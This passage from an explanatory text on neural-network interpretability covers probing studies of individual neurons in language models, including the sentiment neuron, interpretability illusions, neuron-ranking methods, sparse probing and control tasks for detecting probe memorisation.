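In another experiment on the same dataset, Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen neurons. Most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone, whose score was in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has only a 2.4% chance of including the sentiment neuron, so nearly all these classifiers didn't use it. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since each used 100 neurons rather than one. But Donnelly and Roegiest also found other single neurons with accuracy comparable to the sentiment neuron's.

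The sentiment neuron was sufficient for most of the classifier's accuracy but not necessary for it. The experiments removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but left the language model unchanged, so they do not show how the model would behave without the neuron.

The coloured reviews, unlike the accuracy figures, also suggested that the neuron's value at the end of a review may reflect the last few words more than the review as a whole, if the neuron follows the most recent passage. Donnelly and Roegiest tested a similar possibility for the whole final state by adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford dataset. The accuracy of the classifier using all the neurons fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%.

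Adding one word made little difference to accuracy on the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but adding ten positive words reduced it to 50.30%. A classifier that used each neuron's average over the whole text was less accurate on the original Stanford sentences, at 88.03%, but the added words did not reduce its accuracy. These tests concern the full set of neurons, so they are only indirect evidence about the sentiment neuron, but they fit the pattern in the coloured reviews.

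### How a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the text

A clear visual pattern may hold only for the texts the researcher used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, a transformer with 768 neurons in each layer's output. They collected the sentences with the highest activations from four sources: Quora questions, passages from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

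The strongest examples for neuron 221 differed between datasets. On Quora, they included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so a researcher who looked only at Quora might call 221 a neuron for song titles. In the question-answering passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they included characters taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

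To find out how common this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded any property the sentences shared. They did not know whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or sentences drawn at random. Some sets contained the sentences with the highest values along a random direction, which is a weighted combination of all the neurons with randomly chosen weights.

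Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 sets for neurons, 82% of the 33 sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons) and 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences. The strongest examples therefore tend to have something in common, but neurons were no easier to interpret than random directions, at least in a sample of this size. So a recognisable pattern is poor evidence that a neuron has a special role. The annotators also found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four sources.

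Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each source covers only a narrow part of the language, and BERT's representations of the sources are so different that a linear classifier can tell them apart. The second is that BERT gives similar representations to sentences about similar things. A few sentences at one extreme of any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, even if the direction as a whole does not represent what they share. The third is that people sometimes see patterns that are not there, and some annotators reported far more patterns than others.

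Some of the patterns were real. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences from each source into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word steadily rose or fell from group to group. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word combinations, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9% of combinations, though that is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

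The choice of examples can also be misleading within one collection of text. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder. A transcoder is a separately trained substitute for one of the model's feed-forward layers. It has many more units, called features, than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time.

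In their test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of two neurons and had to decide which neuron a further excerpt belonged to. When the ten excerpts were those with the highest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the excerpts came from the whole range of activations, neurons scored noticeably worse than the features. A list of the strongest examples can therefore make a neuron seem to have a single meaning when its weaker activations have several.

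### Neurons that a probe selects for word pairs

A successful probe can also give the wrong impression of what a neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They used sparse probing, which trains a probe on one or a few selected neurons. For each pair, they collected 1,600 passages that ended with the pair and 1,600 near misses, in which one word appeared without the other.

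The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen near miss. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, probes on a single neuron averaged between 0.85 and 0.89, depending on the layer. Probes on eight neurons reached 0.98 or 0.99, and probes on a single transcoder feature averaged between 0.96 and 0.99.

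The researchers then used the idea behind visualisation as a check. For each word pair, they took the best single neuron from the six layers and found the passage of web text that activated it most strongly. They did the same for the best transcoder feature.

| Model | Neurons: strongest passage contains the pair | Transcoder features: strongest passage contains the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.0% | 75.6% |
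| Qwen 3 4B | 0.6% | 21.7% |

A neuron can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose its activation is 3 on "social security", 1 when either word appears without the other, and 9 on football scores. A probe with a threshold of 2 would separate the pair from the near misses perfectly, because none of the test passages contain football scores. In ordinary web text, however, the passages that activate the neuron most would all contain football scores. The neuron's activation distinguishes the pair from the near misses, but it would be wrong to call it a "social security" neuron.

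The check is strict because it uses only the passage that activates the neuron most. A neuron that responded almost equally strongly to 50 word pairs could fail the check for 49 of them. Failure therefore shows only that something else activates the neuron more than the pair does, and the neuron may still be related to the pair.

The results for Qwen also show that AUC is a poor guide to which units will pass. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder for that model with a more standard method. Its features had about the same AUC as those in the table, but their strongest passage contained the word pair only 2.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the first transcoder. This difference came from how the transcoders were trained.

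Neurons in other kinds of model may do better. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and it uses only a few of them for each word, so it has many more neurons than an ordinary model that does a similar amount of computation per word. For neurons in these experts, the strongest passage contained the word pair 20.1% of the time, close to the result for the better Qwen transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard this as preliminary evidence that larger models of this type could have neurons with more specific meanings.

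## Which neurons carry the information, and how many are needed?

A successful probe on a whole layer shows only that the information is somewhere in that layer. To find out which neurons carry it, researchers have to compare groups of neurons, and there are too many groups to compare them all. One layer of BERT has 768 neurons, and each can be in a group or out of it, so there are $2^{768}$ possible groups, or about $1.6 \times 10^{231}$. Even if researchers consider only groups of ten neurons, there are about $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ of them, and a computer that tested a million every second would need almost 600 million years.

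Torroba Hennigen and colleagues point out that choosing the best group of neurons is NP-hard in general. This means no known method is both fast and certain to find the best group in every case.

Most researchers therefore rank the neurons by some score and test only the top groups, such as the first 10 or the first 50. This leaves 768 groups to test in a BERT layer, but a single ranking may not give the best group of every size. In the earlier example, neuron $a$ gives 63% accuracy by itself, $b$ does no better than chance, and the two together give 100%. Suppose a third neuron, $c$, has independent noise and gives 70% by itself. The best single neuron is then $c$, but the best pair is $a$ and $b$, so no ranking can give both.

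### Ranking by probe weights

Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons by the size of their weights in a linear probe with L1 and L2 penalties, a combination that statisticians call the elastic net. A part-of-speech probe has a separate list of weights for each label, so the method has to merge the lists:

1. For each label, sort the neurons by the absolute value of their weights.
2. From the top of each list, take the neurons that together make up a small share of that label's total weight.
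3. Put these neurons at the start of the ranking.
4. Raise the share a little, add any new neurons to the end of the ranking, and repeat until the share reaches 100%.

A neuron with a large weight for a single label can therefore rank high. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that in practice each label contributes about the same number of neurons to the top of the ranking. If ten neurons matter for one label and only two for another, the top ten includes five neurons for each label, so three unimportant neurons rank above five important ones. They instead ranked neurons by their mean absolute weight across all labels, which worked better in their early experiments.

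The ranking also depends on the strength of the penalties, which Dalvi and colleagues chose by hand. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, automated the choice by giving each pair of penalty strengths a score:

$$S(\lambda_1, \lambda_2) = 0.5\,(A_t - A_b) - 0.5\,(A_z - A_l)$$

Here $A_t$ is the probe's accuracy when only the top 20% of neurons keep their activations and the rest are set to zero, and $A_b$ is the same for the bottom 20%. $A_z$ is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and $A_l$ is the accuracy with them. The score is high when the penalties produce a clear difference between the top and the bottom of the ranking and reduce accuracy only slightly.

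### Zeroing neurons and retraining the probe

Durrani and colleagues applied the method to BERT and three other models. For each word, they joined the activations from BERT's embedding layer and its 12 later layers, which gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. They trained a probe on all of them and then set most of the activations to zero in the test data.

The tasks included part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging, chunking (dividing a sentence into short phrases) and CCG supertagging. A CCG supertag describes how a word combines with the words around it. The tag for a transitive verb, for instance, specifies a noun phrase on each side.

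| Neurons with their activations intact | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunking | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.04% | 92.09% | 95.01% | 92.16% |
| Top 20% | 90.16% | 84.32% | 89.01% | 75.13% |
| Random 20% | 28.45% | 64.28% | 75.83% | 71.11% |
| Bottom 20% | 16.86% | 59.02% | 66.82% | 59.13% |

For part of speech, the top fifth of neurons is far better than a random fifth. For CCG supertags, the difference is only 4 points. Durrani and colleagues conclude that information about more complex tasks is spread more widely across the network, with more redundancy.

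The gap between the top and bottom neurons is large partly because the researchers chose the penalties to make it large. The comparison with random neurons is fairer, since the researchers did not use random neurons to choose the penalties.

Even so, zeroing tests the probe's weights more directly than it tests the information in the neurons. With duplicate neurons, it can disable a probe even if the probe splits its weight equally between them. Suppose both have an activation of 4 for plural nouns and 2 for singular ones, and the probe computes

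$$\text{score} = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 3$$

which is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones. If a researcher sets $x_2$ to zero, the score becomes −1 for plural nouns and −2 for singular ones, and the probe answers "singular" every time. Yet a new probe trained on $x_1$ alone would compute $x_1 - 3$ and always be right.

Zeroing therefore measures how much a given probe relies on the remaining neurons, and retraining measures how well a new probe can predict from them. Dalvi and colleagues did both with their translation model. The results below are for English part of speech, where the probe on all neurons was 93.5% accurate.

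| Neurons kept | Rest set to zero, same probe | New probe trained on the kept neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

A new probe recovers most of the accuracy from the bottom fifth of neurons, which looks almost useless after zeroing. Both retrained probes still score below the 91.6% from giving each word its most frequent tag. The results show that much of the information is available outside the top neurons, but not that it goes beyond what could be predicted from the word alone.

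The results for CCG supertags in BERT need similar caution because Durrani and colleagues chose the penalties separately for each task. If the chosen penalties spread the weight more evenly for CCG than for part of speech, a random fifth of the neurons would keep more of the probe's score for CCG, even if the information were laid out the same way for both. The pattern also varies between models. In ELMo, an older LSTM model, the top fifth reached 68.19% on CCG supertags and a random fifth only 41.17%.

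When Dalvi and colleagues trained new probes on only 10% of the neurons, probes on the top-ranked neurons beat probes on the bottom-ranked ones by an average of 12.8 points in their translation model and 25.5 points in their language model. The largest gap was for German part of speech in the language model, at 87.2% against 41.7%. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that the translation model spreads its information more widely, but add that the difference between the models could come from their architecture, since the translation model read sentences in both directions and the language model in only one.

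### How many neurons a linear probe needs

To find a small group that is sufficient, Durrani and colleagues used retraining:

1. Train a probe on all the neurons and record its accuracy.
2. Rank the neurons by weight.
3. Train a new probe on the top neurons in the ranking.
4. Add another 1% of the neurons and retrain, until the accuracy is within 0.5 percentage points of the accuracy with all neurons.

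The results for BERT were:

| Task | Neurons selected (of 9,984) | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, selected neurons | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 96.04% | 95.86% | 14.45 | 31.68 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 92.09% | 92.12% | 5.77 | 27.17 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 95.01% | 94.99% | 16.30 | 29.19 |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 | 92.16% | 92.36% | 7.33 | 15.06 |

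The part-of-speech probe lost 0.18 points when it used 400 neurons instead of 9,984. Those 400 are sufficient, but they may not be the smallest sufficient group. The search follows a single ranking in steps of about 100 neurons, so a different group of 300 might do equally well.

The number of neurons needed also depends on how much loss of accuracy is tolerated. When Durrani and colleagues allowed a loss of about 2 points, the search stopped at 250 neurons for part of speech and 698 for CCG supertags. The 698 neurons gave 91.73% accuracy on the test set, 0.43 points below the accuracy with all neurons. That meets even the stricter tolerance on the test data, so CCG supertags require fewer than 1,500 neurons.

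The number of neurons needed was often similar in models of different sizes. Part of speech took 368 neurons in ELMo and 400 in BERT, although ELMo has 3,072 neurons in total and BERT has more than three times as many. These counts are 12% and 4% of the totals, so the percentages alone would make the information look much more concentrated in BERT. The counts for CCG supertags varied more, from 1,014 in ELMo to 2,365 in a transformer version of ELMo.

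The last two columns give the probes' selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task in which each word type has a random label. The control accuracy is therefore the real accuracy minus the selectivity. For part of speech, it fell from 81.6% with all the neurons to 64.2% with the selected 400. With fewer neurons, the probe is less able to memorise random labels but predicts the real ones almost as well. For CCG supertags, control accuracy fell less, from 84.8% to 77.3%, perhaps because a probe on 1,500 neurons can still memorise more of the random labels.

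### Adding one neuron at a time

A greedy search selects neurons without using probe weights. It starts with the neuron that predicts best by itself, then repeatedly adds whichever neuron improves the prediction most. In the example with $a$, $b$ and $c$, it would choose $c$ first, then $a$, and then $b$. It would find the useful pair, $a$ and $b$, but would also include $c$, which isn't needed.

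To choose 50 of 768 neurons one at a time, a researcher would have to train 768 probes to pick the first, 767 to pick the second, and 37,175 in all, for one property in one language. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted to study 36 languages, so they looked for a probe they could train once and then apply to any group of neurons.

Their solution was to model the activations themselves. For each value $v$ of a property, such as past or present tense, the probe describes the activations $h$ with a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution, which has a mean $\mu_v$ for each neuron and a matrix $\Sigma_v$ of the neurons' variances and covariances. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each value:

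$$p(v \mid h) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v)}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_{v'}, \Sigma_{v'})}$$

A Gaussian distribution has a convenient property here. To get the distribution for a smaller group of neurons, it is enough to keep the means of those neurons and the matching rows and columns of the matrix. The search then works as follows:

1. Estimate the means and the matrix for each value from the training words.
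2. For each neuron, calculate how much probability the one-neuron probe gives to the correct values on held-out words, and keep the best neuron.
3. Pair each remaining neuron with the ones already chosen, and keep the best addition.
4. Continue until the group has 50 neurons, then measure its performance on a separate test set.

This Gaussian probe is not linear, so it can use a neuron that has the same average activation for past and present tense but varies much more for past tense. A linear probe cannot use such a neuron by itself. The Gaussian probe could also use the two neurons from the earlier example, which match for plural nouns and differ for singular ones, because their covariance differs between singular and plural. The greedy search might still miss this pair, since neither neuron helps until the other is in the group.

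Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that about 35 of the 768 neurons in multilingual BERT's final layer were enough for most of the information their probe could extract, averaged over languages and grammatical attributes. For fastText, which gives each word the same representation in every sentence, the figure was about 10. Two BERT neurons were enough to separate most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. Using the whole representation improved accuracy little or not at all compared with using 50 neurons.

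The 35 neurons here and the 400 in Durrani and colleagues' study come from different tasks and different criteria for how many neurons are enough. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues predicted one attribute at a time, such as tense, from a single layer, and adding neurons stopped helping much at roughly 35. Durrani and colleagues predicted a whole set of part-of-speech tags from 13 layers and required nearly full accuracy.

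The figure of 35 also depends on the assumption that activations are normally distributed, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues consider unlikely. Where the assumption fails, adding an informative neuron can make the probe's predictions worse. They needed a different statistical model to find two fastText neurons that together were informative about number in Portuguese, which the Gaussian search had not favoured. The search can therefore level off while other neurons still contain usable information.

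### Comparing average activations

The simplest method requires no probe. Antverg and Belinkov calculate the average activation $q_j(z)$ of neuron $j$ for each value $z$ of a property, and rank the neurons by the differences between these averages:

$$r_j = \sum_{z, z'} \left| q_j(z) - q_j(z') \right|$$

For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, this method ranks neurons by how much each neuron's average activation differs between the two values. It takes only averaging and sorting, so it is much faster than either of the other methods.

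Because the method scores each neuron separately, it misses neurons like $b$. It also ignores how much a neuron's activation varies. The average activations of $a$ for plural and singular differ by 2, and its noise has a standard deviation of 3. Suppose another neuron's averages differ by only 0.5, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold halfway between its averages would be right more than 99% of the time, but the method would rank it below $a$. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the neuron's noise would correct this.

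The rankings agreed well across languages. For grammatical number in layer 7 of multilingual BERT, the top 100 neurons for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common, while two random sets of 100 would share about 13. The Gaussian method rarely produced such agreement, and Antverg and Belinkov regard this as a possible weakness of the method.

### Limiting the probe to k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most $k$ neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski later applied this method to word pairs. Gurnee and colleagues probed feed-forward neurons in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties, including part of speech and verb tense. Researchers can choose the $k$ neurons by any of the rankings above or by two methods that Gurnee and colleagues added.

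The first, adaptive thresholding, gradually shrinks the group:

1. Keep only the neurons whose average activations differ most between examples with and without the property.
2. Train a linear probe on them.
3. Keep the neurons with the largest weights and train a new probe on those.
4. Repeat with fewer neurons each time, from 256 down to 1.

Retraining the probe after each round of removing neurons is more reliable than ranking the neurons once and keeping the desired number from the top, because each new probe can shift weight to near-duplicates of the removed neurons.

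The second method, optimal sparse probing, uses an algorithm that calculates an upper limit on how well the untried groups could do, and stops when none of them could beat the best one found. For small $k$, this proves that the chosen group is the best possible for a linear probe among the neurons that pass the same first filter as in adaptive thresholding. A neuron like $b$, whose average does not differ between the classes, would not pass.

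For each model and value of $k$, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the probes' F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a probe's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds). They expected larger models to concentrate each property in fewer neurons. This happened with programming languages and facts about people, but the number of neurons needed for part of speech hardly changed with model size. One possible reason is that part of speech is so useful for predicting text that even small models learn it.

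Precision and recall also show whether a selected neuron matches the linguist's label. One neuron in the largest model had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it was active on all of them but also on adjacent prepositions and some other participles. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general, because it was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones. Both neurons were related to the property being probed, but the label described their behaviour only roughly.

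When a probe fails with one neuron but succeeds with three, the result can have more than one explanation. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female football players. A model could represent this category with three neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, or with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football players. The probe's accuracy would not distinguish between these two cases.

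A probe with a small $k$ can also miss redundant neurons. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again to find all the relevant ones.

### Why accuracy is a poor way to compare rankings

Most of these studies tested a ranking with the same kind of probe that had produced it. Antverg and Belinkov separated the effect of the ranking from that of the probe by combining different rankings and probes. They tested nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes, using activations from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, so there were 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

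For each combination, they tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with seven rankings of the neurons. Three came from the linear weights, the greedy Gaussian search and the class averages. Three more reversed these, putting the supposedly least useful neurons first, and the seventh was random. They trained each probe on the top $k$ neurons of each ranking, for $k$ up to 150.

In almost half of the 156 cases, the results were as expected, and both probes did best with the normal rankings, worse with the random one and worst with the reversed ones. The other cases followed two surprising patterns:

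- In some, beyond a certain number of neurons, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own.
- In others, the linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its own, because the Gaussian probe's accuracy stalled or fell as it received more neurons. It sometimes ended up below the accuracy of always choosing the most frequent value.

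Someone who tested each probe only with its own method's ranking could therefore conclude that a bad ranking was better than a good one. Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's success in the first pattern partly to memorisation. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity than the linear probe in every case once the groups were large enough. Most of the part-of-speech cases followed this first pattern. Many function words, such as pronouns and determiners, have a fixed part of speech, so a probe can do well by remembering them. In the second pattern, the activations did not fit the Gaussian model.

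A fair comparison of rankings uses the same probe for each. For small groups, the linear probe was more accurate with neurons chosen by the greedy Gaussian search than with those chosen by its own weights, but for larger groups its own ranking was better. The ranking by class averages was usually somewhat worse than both, although its neurons had more effect on multilingual BERT's predictions when Antverg and Belinkov altered them.

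The rankings were still informative. Each probe generally did best with a ranking in its normal order, worse with a random order, and worst with the reversed order. In all 156 cases, the three methods also shared more of their top 100 neurons than the 1.7 expected by chance. The methods pick out some of the same useful neurons, but accuracy alone is a poor guide to which method ranks them best. Results for a second multilingual model, XLM-R, were very similar.

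### What "localised" and "distributed" mean

Researchers often describe a property as localised in a few neurons or distributed across many. These terms are precise only when tied to a particular measurement, and the studies use different measurements.

| Measurement | Localised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons that make up 25% of a label's total probe weight | A few | Dozens |
| Top-ranked neurons that a retrained probe needs for nearly full accuracy | Few | Many |
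| Information in the best 2, 10 and 50 neurons | Little increase after the first few | Continues to increase |

Dalvi and colleagues used the share of weight and found that nouns, verbs and adjectives each involved several dozen neurons in their translation models, while sentence-final punctuation and question adverbs such as "where" involved fewer than ten, and months of the year only a couple. The ten words that activated one neuron most strongly were the names of nine months and "presidential". Labels that cover only a few words generally needed fewer neurons than labels that cover thousands. Durrani and colleagues found a similar difference in BERT and other models, where interjections and the word "to" needed fewer neurons than plural proper nouns.

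Share of weight is the weakest of these measurements because it depends on the penalties used to train the probe. A stronger L1 penalty would make the same activations look more localised.

Durrani and colleagues also counted the selected neurons in each layer. In most models, the neurons for part of speech were mainly in the lower layers and those for CCG supertags in the higher ones, but in BERT they were spread over all layers. The same caution applies here, since neighbouring layers often carry much of the same information and the penalties influence which layer's neurons the probe gives weight to.

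Even the retraining test shows only that a small group is sufficient. Other neurons may carry the same information, as they did with the sentiment neuron. To show that a property is found only in a small group, researchers would have to remove that group, train a new probe on the rest, and find that it fails. Dalvi and colleagues' probes on the bottom fifth of the ranking are close to such a test. These probes reached 87.2% accuracy on English part of speech, which suggests that the top neurons are not the only ones that carry the information.

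### Neurons shared by different kinds of agreement

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to larger models in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They asked whether a model uses the same neurons for different grammatical rules, and studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B.

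They used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are nearly identical, but one is grammatical and the other is not. Instead of training a probe, the researchers selected neurons with a statistical test:

1. Run both sentences of every pair through the model and record each neuron's activation at the last token (a word or part of a word).
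2. Take the absolute value of each activation.
3. For each neuron, compare the values for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error.
4. Select the 1% of neurons with the largest result, across the outputs of all layers.

In Gemma, this selects 870 of 87,040 neurons. The t-test avoids the problem with unadjusted averages, because a large difference counts for less if the activations vary a lot. But taking absolute values discards the sign, so a neuron whose activation was always 2 for grammatical sentences and −2 for ungrammatical ones would show no difference.

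The selection was consistent. When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and selected neurons using each half, between 63% and 95% of the selected neurons were the same, depending on the phenomenon. Two random selections would share 1%. The overlap was also about 1% when the researchers randomly labelled half of the grammatical sentences "ungrammatical", so the consistency does not come from a few neurons that always have unusual activations.

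They then compared the neurons for different phenomena. BLiMP has three categories of agreement: between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), between subjects and verbs, and between anaphors such as "herself" and the words they refer to.

| Type of agreement | Average overlap between phenomena of this type |
|---|---|
| Determiner–noun | 68.91% |
| Subject–verb | 40.29% |
| Anaphor | 23.10% |

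Some of the overlap within a category probably comes from similar test sentences. The highest overlap between any two phenomena, 86.05%, was for two versions of determiner–noun agreement that differ only in whether the noun or the determiner changes. The overlap between different types of agreement is therefore more informative, and it ranged from 15.26% to 23.17%, compared with 5.72% to 8.23% between agreement and other phenomena. No neuron was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena in any model, which is evidence against a general set of grammar neurons, at least at this cut-off.

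Kryvosheieva and colleagues also checked whether the agreement neurons respond to unexpected words in general. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, changing the meaning but keeping the sentences grammatical. The neurons selected by comparing these sentences with the originals overlapped by 13.33% with the agreement neurons. This is only slightly below the lowest overlap between two types of agreement, so some of the overlap between agreement types may have little to do with agreement.

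In the Russian and Chinese tests, which used only Gemma, phenomena in the same category again tended to share more neurons than those in different categories, though not for every type of agreement. The neurons for agreement phenomena overlapped by an average of 9.99% between English and Russian, compared with 2.22% between English and Chinese. In a comparison of 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more of their subject–verb agreement neurons.

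Finally, the researchers set the selected neurons to zero inside the model, which can change the model's own behaviour, unlike zeroing a probe's inputs. For each phenomenon, they used half of the sentence pairs to select neurons and the other half to measure accuracy, which is how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Zeroing the selected 1% of neurons reduced accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points for a random 1%.

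The drop in accuracy varied widely between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by an average of only 3.9 in the other five, including 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B. Ablation did not have larger effects on phenomena whose neurons were selected more consistently. Each ablation removed all the neurons selected for one phenomenon, whether or not other phenomena shared them. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that further interventions are needed to find out how much the models rely on the shared neurons for agreement.

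## Did the probe read the property or learn it?

A language model's activations usually identify the current input word. A probe for part of speech could therefore memorise during training that "eat" is a verb and "dogs" is a noun, and use the activations only to identify the word. Testing on new sentences does not expose this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. The probe would generalise to the new sentences, but the list of verbs would be in the probe's weights rather than in the model.

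The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares probing to training a network to recognise objects in a camera's photographs. If the network succeeds, nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

Memorising words is harder to detect than ordinary overfitting, because a probe that had memorised a list of words would pass an ordinary held-out test. Such a test was enough to expose overfitting in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which probed models for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Of the 591 probes that fitted their training data well, 426 failed almost completely on the test data.

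### A control task with five words

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how well a probe can memorise by training it on an artificial control task. The control task uses the same activations and the same set of labels as the linguistic task, but assigns each distinct word a random label that it keeps in every sentence. The model cannot have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to learn them itself.

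Here is a constructed example with five words and two labels:

| Word | Real label | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| cats | noun | verb |
| dogs | noun | noun |
| eat | verb | noun |
| sleep | verb | verb |
| fish | noun or verb | verb |

Suppose the test sentences are "cats eat fish", "dogs eat fish", "cats sleep" and "dogs fish", ten words in total, and the training text contains the same words in the same proportions.

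One probe memorises the most common label of each word. On the real task it gets nine words out of ten right, and its one mistake is labelling "fish" a noun in "dogs fish". On the control task it gets all ten right. Its selectivity, the real score minus the control score, is 90 − 100 = −10 percentage points.

Another probe uses a neuron whose activation is high for nouns and low for verbs in each sentence, but it cannot tell individual words apart. It gets all ten real labels right. On the control task, it can only choose one label for all the nouns and one for all the verbs. Four of the six nouns have the control label "verb", and the four verbs are split evenly between the two labels, so it gets at most six out of ten right. Its selectivity is 100 − 60 = 40 points.

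A perfect memoriser's score on a control task depends on how many test words also occur in the training data. If 5% of the test words are new and guessing is right 15% of the time, the memoriser scores 95% + 0.05 × 15% = 95.75%.

### What control tasks showed about ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 39,832 sentences of newspaper text and 45 part-of-speech tags. The multilayer probes in the table have one layer of hidden units between the activations and the labels, which lets them learn nonlinear rules.

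| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on part of speech and 21.6 points more accurate on random labels, so its small advantage on part of speech could come from memorising. The linear probe also got 71.2% of the random labels right, so using a linear probe reduces memorising but doesn't eliminate it.

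Reducing the probe's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 barely lowered its accuracy on part of speech. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, and in Durrani and colleagues' experiments, so did giving the probe fewer neurons. Dropout, a common method of preventing overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably raise selectivity.

The results were worse for a harder task, in which the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. In the control version, each word type was assigned one arbitrary target, which was either itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The multilayer probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so it learned arbitrary rules slightly better than grammatical ones.

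Control tasks also changed the comparison between ELMo's two layers. The untrained network in the table below has random weights but receives ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: selectivity | Multilayer: accuracy | Multilayer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
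| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

A probe predicts part of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, which does about as well as an untrained network. But the second layer has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the input words, so a probe can more easily identify a word and use its usual label. The Stanford NLP Group post adds that the figures are consistent with this explanation but do not confirm it.

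Selectivity measures how well a probe can memorise, not how much it memorised on the real task, so a probe with low selectivity may still have relied on grammatical information. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity shows that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but this is too strong if the property is how a word functions in its sentence. Nouns tend to have similar embeddings even without context, so a probe can learn one rule for a whole cluster of nouns but must learn random labels word by word. Such a probe would have high selectivity and still call "fish" a noun in every sentence, even where it is a verb.

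### Testing on words the probe has not seen

A simpler safeguard is to test the probe only on words absent from its training data, as Conneau and colleagues did for tense and number. This makes a control task unnecessary, because no probe can predict the random label of a new word.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) used such a split to probe language models for character counts. A word has the same count in every sentence, so a probe could easily memorise it. The paper argues that control tasks do not suit this problem and that testing a simple linear probe on unseen words is sufficient protection.

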